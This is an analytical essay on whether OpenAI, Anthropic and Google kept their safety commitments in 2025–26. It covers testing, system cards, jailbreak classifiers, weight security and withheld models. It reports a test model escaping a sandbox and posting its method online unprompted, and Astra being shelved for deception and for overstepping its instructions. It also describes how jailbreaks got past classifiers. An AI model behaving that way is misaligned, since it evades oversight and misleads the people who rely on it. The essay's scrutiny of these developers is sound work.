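
Johannes Heidecke, then the head of OpenAI's safety systems, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI said automated tests accounted for much of the time saved. This point has some merit. Software can put thousands of questions to a model in the time a person needs for a few, so the number of days is a poor measure of how much testing took place.

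Two other complaints are harder to answer with automation. OpenAI had promised to fine-tune special versions of its models to check whether people could misuse them, for example to make biological weapons. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on chosen material, can reveal abilities that ordinary questions miss. The Financial Times found that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. The safety report on o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, included a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but none for newer models. A former employee also criticised OpenAI for testing "checkpoints", or intermediate versions of a model, instead of the version it released. OpenAI said the two were nearly identical.

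The missing fine-tuning tests are the best evidence that a practice got worse, since OpenAI had run them on weaker models and apparently skipped them on stronger ones. OpenAI answered that there was no standard requirement for such work and that it documented its methods openly. City AM also reported that some researchers inside the company thought it no longer tested rigorously for biological risks. Eight sources are a lot for one story, though they may have been unhappy employees with a selective view. OpenAI's own document also showed that the results were missing.

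### Late and missing system cards

A developer can test a model well without disclosing the results. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, its term for a system card. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had published cards with comparable models. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* called the release one of the most irresponsible in recent memory and noted that Google's announcement never used the word "safety". On April 9, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reported that Google appeared to have broken promises it made to the US government and at international summits.

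Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), which appeared a week later, calls the model the company's most advanced for complex tasks. It defers the detailed technical report until the 2.5 series becomes generally available and promises separate reports on dangerous capabilities. In Kahn and Nolan (2025), *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, an AI governance expert called what Google had published "meager" and "worrisome". *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025) explains that Google wrote technical reports only for models it considered past the experimental stage and kept some safety findings for a separate audit.

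That defence relies heavily on the label "experimental", but the public could use the model from March, and people could misuse it whatever Google called it. In August 2025, British lawmakers accused the company of breaking commitments it made at a 2024 summit to report its models' capabilities and risk assessments publicly. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) describes their letter, which the campaign group PauseAI published.

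OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying that the model did not need one because it was not a frontier model. This reasoning is sensible for a model that adds no new dangers to those of models already available. But OpenAI alone decided which models counted as frontier, and outsiders had no report they could use to check its decision.

These cases show worse disclosure, but not that Google or OpenAI tested the models less. A late model card may mean only that legal review was slow. Still, Google's delay involved a model that many people considered the best in the world at the time. If greater capability made developers more careful about informing the public, that model should have come with more information than its predecessors.

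### Safety teams and their resources

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team under Sutskever and Leike to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured up to then, spread over four years. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders had left, and apparently never gave it the promised share.

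The promise also covered a fixed amount of computing power, so its share of the total would shrink as OpenAI bought more chips. If the company's capacity tripled, the same amount would be less than 7% of it. Still, this case counts most against Sutskever's prediction. OpenAI made the promise because it expected AI to become dangerously powerful, and Sutskever himself led the team, yet the people with the strongest fears couldn't keep the resources that the company had publicly given them. The team did not exist before July 2023, so OpenAI may still have spent more on alignment in 2024 than in 2022, but it has not published figures that would settle this.

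A similar dispute broke out in August 2026, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the Hugging Face hack. The team judged whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson said in a statement added to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI preparedness team*. The spokesperson said that the company's research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

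The two sides disagree more about how to describe the change than about the facts. Both accept that OpenAI gave responsibility for areas such as biology and cybersecurity to senior people within existing teams. Apparently nobody lost a job. Constantin worried that no single team now had a complete view, while OpenAI's answer implies that Jain has one. Moving specialists closer to the people who build models could speed up the specialists' work, but it could also make it harder for them to object to a launch that their colleagues have spent months preparing.

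The reorganisation is poor evidence that OpenAI was spending less on safety, because the company was greatly expanding its monitoring of models in the same weeks. The loss of experienced people is more worrying. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* listed among recent departures Heidecke, former safety team leader Sandhini Agarwal, and Joshua Achiam, who had led work on the company's mission. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused some of its work. If he is right, staff can still influence the company, though they may have to threaten to leave.

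### "Not a safe AI company"

OpenAI's critics had often held up Anthropic as the careful alternative. On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. *The MisAnthropic Statement* concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" because it warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". The signatories also accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its pledges and lobbying for rules that serve its own interests.

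*Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that more than 1,000 people had signed by November 24. They include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart and Connor Leahy, the former student who decided in 2019 not to publish his copy of GPT-2. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) noted that accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible, had also signed. Guillaume Verdon, who founded their movement, presumably doesn't object to Anthropic's speed. The signatories seem to be united by distrust of a company that claims a special right to build dangerous AI because of its good intentions. The number of signatures shows how widespread that distrust is, but it isn't evidence about how Anthropic tests or protects its models.

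Anthropic has publicly defended itself against its critics in general. A spokesperson told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the company sought "a race to the top on safety" by showing that careful developers can succeed commercially, which would make others compete on safety. In September, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in protest, Anthropic said it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

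The race model gives some reason to doubt the first defence. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, which turned one team into two, and in the model an extra team usually adds danger when teams know how far along the others are. Armstrong and colleagues thought that dividing teams would help only in very specific situations. But the model leaves out the possibility that customers or investors will punish developers they find unsafe, which could make a race to the top work. A careful company with good products gives those customers an alternative.

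The clearest argument that Anthropic's practice got worse is that it weakened its safety policy in February 2026 by dropping a promise to pause on its own if necessary. That was a change in its written commitments. The charge that Anthropic is racing describes less of a change, since it has built frontier models for most of its existence, but those models are now closer to the danger the company warns about. In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude wrote more than 80% of its internal code, and it called for a way for developers around the world to pause together. A company that sees the danger but waits for an agreement is behaving much as the race model predicts.

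Dario Amodei made a stronger promise at the stock exchange on the day of the listing, saying that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe. He added, "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure." Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint four of the company's seven directors, exists to protect the company's mission from such pressure, but all seven co-founders and a majority of voting shareholders can together dissolve it.

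## Did crossing danger thresholds bring stronger safeguards and security?

Until 2025, the leading developers could defend each release by arguing that the model was too weak to help anyone cause a catastrophe, but that year this argument began to fail. Bengio and colleagues found that several companies added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic did so in May and OpenAI in July, and Google also reported early warnings.

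All three companies had published rules for this situation, so an observer can compare their actions with their promises. But the companies also wrote those rules, ran or commissioned most of the tests, and decided for themselves whether their precautions were good enough.

### The tests of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with a basic scientific education, such as an undergraduate degree, obtain or make such weapons and use them. Models well below the threshold get baseline protections called ASL-2, and models that reach it need ASL-3.

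In February 2025, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7 under ASL-2. The model was far enough below the threshold for stricter protections, but it had improved on some biological tests. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company then decided to launch its next top model with the stricter protections, even if it had not yet established that the model needed them. It wanted to be ready early and expected to have to refine the protections once they were in use.

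That next model was Claude Opus 4. In its most informative test, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans. The group without Claude scored 25% on average, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%.

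Anthropic defines uplift as the second score divided by the first. It had decided that uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. The table compares Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model that Anthropic released at the same time.

| Test | Anthropic's mark | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift in planning | 2.8 or less is acceptable | 2.53 | 1.70 |
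| First long virology task | Below 0.5 is reassuring, above 0.8 points to ASL-3 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Second long virology task | Same | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Questions on biological weapons answered better than experts | More than 80% (27 of 33) is a concern | 17 | 17 |

Opus 4's test results conflict. It exceeded the upper threshold on one virology task but did no better than Sonnet 4 on the knowledge questions. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists questioned Opus 4 for three days and found substantially greater risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but also errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding. In the planning trial, Opus 4's uplift was below the limit, which Anthropic could have cited to avoid applying ASL-3. But the groups were small and their scores varied widely. If the group without Claude had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the uplift would have been 2.9. Anthropic judged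 the result too close to rule out the danger.

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of the research group Epoch AI asked how exactly Anthropic had got from its evidence to its decision, and whether such tests measure the risk of amateurs developing biological weapons at all. Someone can write a convincing plan without having the materials or laboratory skill to carry it out, and Anthropic itself called written trials a much weaker stand-in for real attempts. Nine months later, Anthropic (2026) reported that even a large laboratory trial had produced ambiguous results, and that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

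In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, acknowledged that the company was not certain Opus 4 posed a severe risk. Anthropic described activating the stricter safeguards as precautionary, but the test results left it little choice. According to its announcement, its policy requires stricter protections for any model that it has not shown to be sufficiently far below a threshold. Anthropic did freely choose to prepare for Opus 4 before it had the results.

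### How the classifiers work

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but people get around this training with jailbreaks, prompts that make a model ignore its restrictions. Anthropic worried most about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a field. The experts it consulted thought a novice would need help with dozens of questions over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that extracts a single answer would be much less useful.

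Anthropic's main new defence was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that sort text into harmful and harmless. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company builds them. Researchers first list permitted and forbidden kinds of content in ordinary language, such as explanations of school chemistry (permitted) and advice on acquiring restricted chemicals (forbidden). A language model then writes example questions and answers of both kinds. To make the examples more varied, the researchers use software to translate them, rephrase them and rewrite them as jailbreak attempts. They then train the classifiers on the results.

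The input classifier checks what the user asks. The output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it, and stops the model as soon as the estimated danger passes a set limit. An attacker has to get past the model's own training and both classifiers at once. Anthropic can also update the classifiers without changing Claude. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) states that the company could produce a new classifier in under an hour, although testing and installing it might take days. In one experiment, training on variations of earlier attacks cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%.

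### How well they work and what they cost

Before using the classifiers in a product, Anthropic offered rewards of up to $15,000 to people who could defeat a prototype. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the 405 people they invited spent more than 3,000 hours trying. Nobody got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused far too many harmless requests.

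The result did not hold for long. In a later public challenge against other early classifiers, 339 people got past the defences on the first question, and four of them did so on all eight, taking about 50 hours each on average. The answers those four obtained were mostly less detailed than an unprotected model's would have been.

Anthropic protected Opus 4 at launch with yet another system, which used smaller classifiers and aimed for fewer false alarms. It warned that this system might be weaker than the earlier results implied. In automated tests, the classifiers blocked 99.7% of 10,000 attempts to get answers to harmful biology questions. But those attempts used known jailbreaks, and a determined attacker would look for a new one.

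Anthropic expected a highly effective universal jailbreak to be publicly available on at most 10 to 20% of days, or about 36 to 73 days a year. The company relied on finding and blocking each jailbreak before anyone could use it to get weeks of help. It paid people to report jailbreaks and hired firms to watch public forums and black markets for them.

Whether this meets the ASL-3 standard depends on how one reads the requirement for measures that make Anthropic "robust to persistent attempts" at misuse. Anthropic took this to mean significant obstacles on the most likely paths to harm, and acknowledged that a stricter reading was possible. Its reading is reasonable, because no filter stops everything and a standard of perfection would rule out any release. But the reading also suited the company, which chose it when it already had a product to launch.

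The research version of the classifiers increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7% and made it refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. Anthropic said the increase in computing power would be only "moderate" in the released product. Even so, this was a real sacrifice for a company that sells access to its models and was not legally required to filter them.

By January 2026, Anthropic had greatly reduced the computing power its classifiers needed to guard against jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company first strengthened the system by having one classifier read each answer together with the question. In tests, attackers found serious weaknesses at about half the earlier rate, but this classifier needed about 50% more computing power than the older pair. The researchers then added a lightweight first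 check, which uses calculations the main model has already made and passes only suspicious exchanges to the more demanding check. The final design needed less than a fortieth of the single classifier's computing power and flagged 0.05% of customers' traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found a jailbreak that gave fully detailed answers to all eight test questions. The paper also reports that, outside the reward programme, experts with automated tools had beaten an intermediate version.

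Outside evidence supports a similar conclusion. The UK government's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But between two models released six months apart, the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose fortyfold, from minutes to several hours. That increase would deter a casual user much more than a patient group.

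### OpenAI's first High designation

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on July 17, 2025. It could browse websites, run code and carry out long tasks for users. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first product OpenAI had classified as High for biological risk, which means a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company had no definitive evidence of this ability. Its earlier models had been close to the threshold, and the new one was slightly better. OpenAI reasoned that a series of small improvements could take a model past the threshold even if no single improvement looked important. This reasoning sensibly addresses a weakness of thresholds, since a developer that compares each model only with the last may never see a jump big enough to worry about.

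OpenAI's protection also had several layers. The company trained the agent to refuse help with weapons and to avoid detailed practical answers on biology that could be used for either beneficial or harmful purposes. A fast classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model identified which of those were dangerous. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the reasoning model missed about one in six dangerous exchanges, and about a third of those it flagged were harmless. OpenAI accepted more false alarms to catch more real dangers. It also looked for and banned users who kept asking about biological threats.

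OpenAI tested the protected product on people with scientific training outside biology. They took hour-long quizzes about two biological agents, once with only ordinary search tools and once with the AI agent as well. With the AI agent, average scores rose from 44.7% to 50.5% on one quiz and fell slightly on the other. OpenAI concluded that it gave no large advantage, but the test was short, and OpenAI expected a real attacker to question a model for weeks or months.

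Outside testers changed the product more directly. AISI found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of the agent, and OpenAI patched them before release. Three months after the reports of rushed tests on o3, the company had invited biologists, a specialist safety organisation and testers from two governments to attack its defences. OpenAI also examined a version of the agent trained not to refuse. This partly answers the complaint about missing fine-tuning tests, though training a model not to refuse differs from training it to be good at dangerous biology.

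The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, praised OpenAI in *Risky Business* for choosing the High classification without waiting for proof. OpenAI took the same approach in August, when it treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High in biology and chemistry, according to the model's system card.

### Google's early warnings

Google DeepMind's safety framework sets an alert threshold below each dangerous level of ability, so that the company has time to prepare before a model reaches that level. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. Google concluded that the model had not reached the dangerous level but that a version released within months might, and said it had sped up its work on safeguards. That August, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that spends longer on hard problems, set off an alert for biological and related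 weapons, and Google released it with additional precautions.

An early alert helps a company avoid the rush that follows when it discovers a danger just before a launch, but outsiders find it harder to check what the company does in response. Anthropic had to switch on a named set of protections and publish an account of them, whereas a company that says it has accelerated its preparations may have done a great deal or very little.

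### Cybersecurity

OpenAI's models improved much faster at hacking than at biology. In August 2025, GPT-5 solved 27% of the challenges in contests that require breaking into a computer system to find hidden text. In November, a specialised coding model solved 76%. On December 10, OpenAI announced that it would plan and test as though each new model could reach its High threshold for cybersecurity. A model at that level could, for example, automate attacks on reasonably well-protected targets.

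Coulton (2025) reported for Bloomberg that OpenAI was training models to respond safely to harmful requests and setting up a Frontier Risk Council of experienced cyber defenders. OpenAI also wanted to make its models better at defence, which made harmful requests harder to filter. Few people need detailed help with dangerous biological viruses, but every security team needs to find flaws in software, and an attacker can ask for the same help. OpenAI could not block the whole subject without making its models useless to defenders.

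Two months later, in February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI had added safeguards against misuse, but the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused it of leaving out safeguards that its own framework required to guard against the model itself deceiving people or sabotaging work. The group argued that OpenAI had therefore broken SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish.

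OpenAI denied this. It said it had intended those safeguards for models that combine High ability in cybersecurity with the ability to work on their own for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the second. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The distinction makes some sense, because a model that needs constant direction has fewer chances to do harm on its own. But OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive way to measure how well a model can work alone for long periods. Uncertainty about ChatGPT agent in biology had led it to add safeguards, but it released GPT-5.3-Codex without the disputed ones. It returned to the stricter approach with Astra in August.

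### Protecting the weights

None of these filters would stop a thief who had copied a model's weights and could question the model for months without anyone watching.

In 2024, the American research organisation RAND published a scale of five security levels for model weights. Each level describes the attackers a developer at that level could probably keep out.

| RAND level | Attackers a developer could probably stop |
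|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who look for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state hackers |
| SL5 | Those hackers' highest-priority operations |

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard is closest to RAND's third level. It covers criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, some insiders, and states that attack many targets at once, but not states that target Anthropic specifically. Anthropic expected Opus 4 to add little to what those states could already do.

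To meet the standard, Anthropic introduced more than 100 new security controls. Staff who need access to the weights must identify themselves with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and their access expires after a limited time. Company computers block software that Anthropic has not approved. The company also began to limit how quickly data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are so large, a strict limit would make copying them slow enough for security staff to have time to notice. For example, copying one terabyte at one megabyte per second would take more than 11 days. Anthropic called its first limits preliminary and expected them to make undetected theft very difficult only after further work.

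Anthropic activated its ASL-3 standard on May 22, 2025 (Crouse, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, 2025), eight days after narrowing it. Until May 14, the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees who work for a foreign state, from the threats it covered. Version 2.2 of the policy excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state (Anthropic, 2026).

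Anthropic called this a minor revision, but its definition of a sophisticated insider includes anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. These employees could steal the weights most easily, and the standard excludes them even if they aren't unusually skilled or working for a government. Anthropic still had controls that applied to them, including a rule that a second person must approve access, and it said it was working on better protection. It may well have been as secure on May 22 as it would have been under the old wording. But it no longer had to show that it could stop such an insider, and the timing suggests that it would have struggled to.

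### Fear of spies

OpenAI published much less about its own security. The system card for ChatGPT agent has a short section that mentions access controls, limits on outgoing data, monitoring and a programme against insider threats. It does not specify which attackers these measures are meant to stop.

The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had restricted which employees could learn about sensitive projects, kept some of its technology on computers without an internet connection and installed fingerprint scanners at the entrances to certain rooms. Systems could connect to the outside world only with explicit approval. The newspaper linked the changes to fears of foreign spying, which grew after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in January. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of distillation, or training a model on another model's answers.

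Someone can distil a model without stealing its weights, and many of OpenAI's measures protect ideas and product plans as much as dangerous abilities. A company would want this protection even if its models were harmless, so commercial rivalry explains OpenAI's security better than fear of capability does. The measures still make a dangerous model harder to steal, so competition can make developers more careful about security. But a company has no commercial reason to tell the public how well it protects its trade secrets.

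Even with generous spending, one company could not reach SL5, the top of RAND's security scale. In February 2026, Anthropic said that it had met ASL-3 at reasonable cost but might be unable to achieve the protections for more powerful models alone. It cited RAND's judgement that SL5 is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. This is plausible because the strongest states can plant agents inside a company, tamper with equipment before it arrives and spend years on a single target.

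Anthropic could still decline to train models that need such protection until governments help. Instead, it separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, arguing that obligations it could not meet were no use. It also launched research projects on unconventional ways to secure its models. If those projects fail and Anthropic carries on, its models will become more attractive to the strongest states before it can keep those states out.

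### New, planned and narrowed precautions

Anthropic had planned most of ASL-3 in advance. It defined the level in its first policy in September 2023. In October 2024 it published a list of intended safeguards, including input and output classifiers, quick responses to new jailbreaks, approval by several people for access to the weights, and a block on unapproved software. All of these were in place when Opus 4 came out. The limits on outgoing data were not on the list, and Anthropic considered them more experimental than its other controls. OpenAI had worked on biological safeguards for more than a year before it released ChatGPT agent.

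The newest change was that both companies were willing to apply strict protections without proof that a model was dangerous. OpenAI went further when it decided to plan for High ability in every new model, because this changed what it assumed about a model before testing began.

Developers narrowed some precautions when the time came to apply them. The insider exclusion and OpenAI's reading of its cybersecurity rules are two examples. Anthropic's classifiers also covered only biological weapons at first, although the threshold includes chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Anthropic had some reason to start with biological weapons, since its biological tests had prompted the concern. It had also expected ASL-3 to require 5–10% of employees to work on security, and it reported 5.2%, counting people in "security-adjacent" roles.

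The companies did strengthen protections when their models crossed a threshold, but they could do so quickly only because they had started work earlier. Anthropic was already building its classifiers in October 2024, when it still considered its models safe to release under ASL-2. If Anthropic had waited until it became concerned about Opus 4, it would have had to delay the launch or release the model without the classifiers.

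## Did developers hold back finished models?

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a finished model, Claude Mythos Preview, but offered it only to selected organisations for defensive security work. The model was far better at finding and exploiting security flaws than anything the company had sold, and Anthropic did not yet have safeguards that could reliably keep that ability from criminals. In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had misbehaved in tests.

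### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. The maintainers of both programs have since fixed both flaws.

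Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes more controlled tests. In CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks in which a model has to reproduce a known flaw from a short description, Mythos Preview succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 67% for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. The gap was much wider when the models had to turn a flaw into a working attack. Opus 4.6 did this with Firefox flaws only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did it reliably. However, the test left out some of the browser's defences.

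Outside testers had the model attack a simulated company network, which they estimated would take an expert more than 10 hours. It was the first model to complete the attack. But nobody was defending the network, and the model failed in a simulation of industrial equipment. It also couldn't find a new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date test environment. These results show a serious danger to badly protected organisations but are weaker evidence of danger to well-defended ones.

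Anthropic shared the model through Project Glasswing, which had 11 named partners. They were the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the hardware makers Apple, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $125 per million of output. The terms allowed only security work. Anthropic monitored requests for misuse but did not block dangerous requests, because defenders also need to make them.

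Anthropic's own staff had been using the model since February 24. The company had first spent 24 hours testing whether an early version might damage its internal systems, a precaution it had never taken before. During later tests, a simulated user told an early version to break out of a closed-off computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model did so, and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure public websites. Withholding a model from customers does not reduce this kind of risk, which arises wherever the developer runs the model.

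### A decision outside the written policy

Anthropic stated in a footnote to the system card that its decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Under that policy, it had examined whether the model could help people make chemical or biological weapons, act harmfully on its own or greatly accelerate research, and had concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. The policy did not bar Anthropic from selling the model, even though the model could break into much of the world's software.

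In the discussion of *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, a commenter disputed that the footnote showed the policy had failed. The commenter thought Anthropic might have meant that the model posed a specific threat that called for a limited release, not that it was dangerously intelligent in general. Both readings can be true, because the policy covered the most extreme disasters, and a wave of cyberattacks could do enormous damage without being one of them.

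A voluntary choice is better evidence for Sutskever's prediction than compliance with a rule, because it suggests that Anthropic's leaders were worried enough to act on their own. But it protects the public less, since the same leaders could decide differently about the next model.

Anthropic may also have been slow to follow the parts of the policy that did apply. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required* argues that the company published its analysis of the model's risks too late. By April 7, many partners had been using the model for several weeks. If that use counted as deployment, the public learned about the risks only after dozens of companies had the model.

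### One model in two versions

Anthropic did not plan to sell Mythos Preview to the public, but it hoped to sell equally capable models once it had better safeguards. On June 9, 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview, it launched Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for the Glasswing partners. The two models have the same weights, but Mythos 5 lacks the Fable 5 filters that would interfere with defensive security work.

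Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two versions compares their underlying model with Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8, which was already generally available.

| Test without the extra filters | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known flaws reproduced in CyberGym | 83.1% | 83.8% | 78.1% |
| Targets in open-source software where the model found a flaw and used it to write to memory | 31.1% | 32.4% | 18.2% |
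| Steps completed, out of 16, in attacks on the engine of the Chrome browser | 9.9 | 10.8 | 5.6 |

Opus 4.8 was nearly as good as the restricted models at reproducing known flaws, but much worse at building attacks. Anthropic released the new model even though it was slightly more dangerous than the one the company had withheld in April. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Fortune that the timing was due to "feeling more confident with our safety guardrails in place".

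Anthropic screens every request to Fable 5 with the kind of two-step classifier it described in January. When the classifiers block an exchange, Opus 4.8 usually answers instead. The classifiers cover cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, attempts to distil the model, and frontier AI development.

Anthropic made the biology filter so broad partly because of an exercise in which six teams had 16 hours to design a way to protect crops from an engineered fungus. Each team paired a biologist with an AI expert. Two of the three teams with a general biologist beat all three teams with a specialist in plant disease. Six teams are too few to prove much, but the result suggested the model could replace some rare expertise.

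These safeguards went beyond Anthropic's written rules. Under its compliance framework, which is separate from the Responsible Scaling Policy, Mythos 5 fell in the lower of two tiers for hacking, but Anthropic still blocked offensive uses. In the tests on Chrome, Fable 5's filters flagged 407 of 410 attempted attacks, though only after 27 turns on average. Participants in an external reward programme found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

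Anthropic still thought that a determined, well-resourced state would have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. It did not believe that any state was making this a priority. This possibility limits how much a company achieves by withholding a model, because the dangerous version remains on its computers.

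### What the restrictions cost users

Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions never involved the weaker model, Opus 4.8. The share varies widely between users. A marketing copywriter may never trigger a filter, while a biologist or security researcher may trigger one throughout the day. Anthropic's apps notify users when they switch them to Opus 4.8. Developers who build on Fable 5 get a refusal by default and have to set up the switch to another model themselves.

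Business customers also had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days so that it could look for attacks spread over many requests. *Behold Mythos!* reports that the new models cost twice as much as Opus 4.8. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz found Fable 5 remarkably useful but noticeably slower, and thought many tasks did not justify the extra time and money.

Anthropic wrote that it had accepted overly broad filters in order to launch Fable 5 sooner. Commercial pressure therefore led to filters that blocked too much rather than too little, which is reassuring as long as the company keeps them. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5, a later model, diverted security requests less often than Fable 5. Anthropic had deliberately kept hacking tasks out of Opus 5's training, so this change probably wasn't just a response to complaints.

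### Sixty-three days compared with nine months

OpenAI took about nine months in 2019 to release all of GPT-2, roughly four times as long as Anthropic took to get from Mythos Preview to Fable 5, even though GPT-2 could do little more harm than writing convincing spam.

The two delays had different purposes. OpenAI used its nine months to find out whether people would misuse smaller versions of GPT-2, then released the full model with no restrictions. Anthropic already knew what Mythos Preview could do, and used its time to build filters and let defenders fix their software. An early release is also less risky for Anthropic, because it can withdraw Fable 5 or change its filters at any time, while OpenAI could not take GPT-2 back after publishing the weights.

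Sixty-three days was long enough to build filters but far too short to repair the world's software. Anthropic wrote in April that the repairs "might take years". The safety of the public release therefore depended entirely on the filters, and anyone who defeated them would have found many systems still unprotected.

On June 12, three days after Fable 5's public release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either version. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order came after researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its filters. Anthropic tested the method and found that several weaker models could find the same flaws.

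In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that applying this standard to everyone would essentially stop all new releases from frontier developers. The objection had merit, because the evidence Anthropic described showed no ability unique to Fable 5. Anthropic then trained a stricter filter, which blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

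Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the US government had also asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners. After that, observers could no longer assume that a developer had chosen to limit a release. Anthropic's April decision is easier to interpret because nothing in its announcement suggests that the government ordered it.

On October 6, six months after April's announcement, Anthropic opened a programme with three levels of access, through which security professionals could apply to use its most capable models with fewer filters. Qualified defenders no longer had to work for one of the organisations Anthropic had picked.

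### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On September 28, it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had done poorly in tests of alignment, which measure whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend.

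Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, describes Jain's account that Astra 6.1 was more prone to deception than its predecessor and more likely to go beyond what it was supposed to do. The combination is especially risky because a user can correct a model that oversteps its instructions if it reports this honestly, but may never find out if it doesn't.

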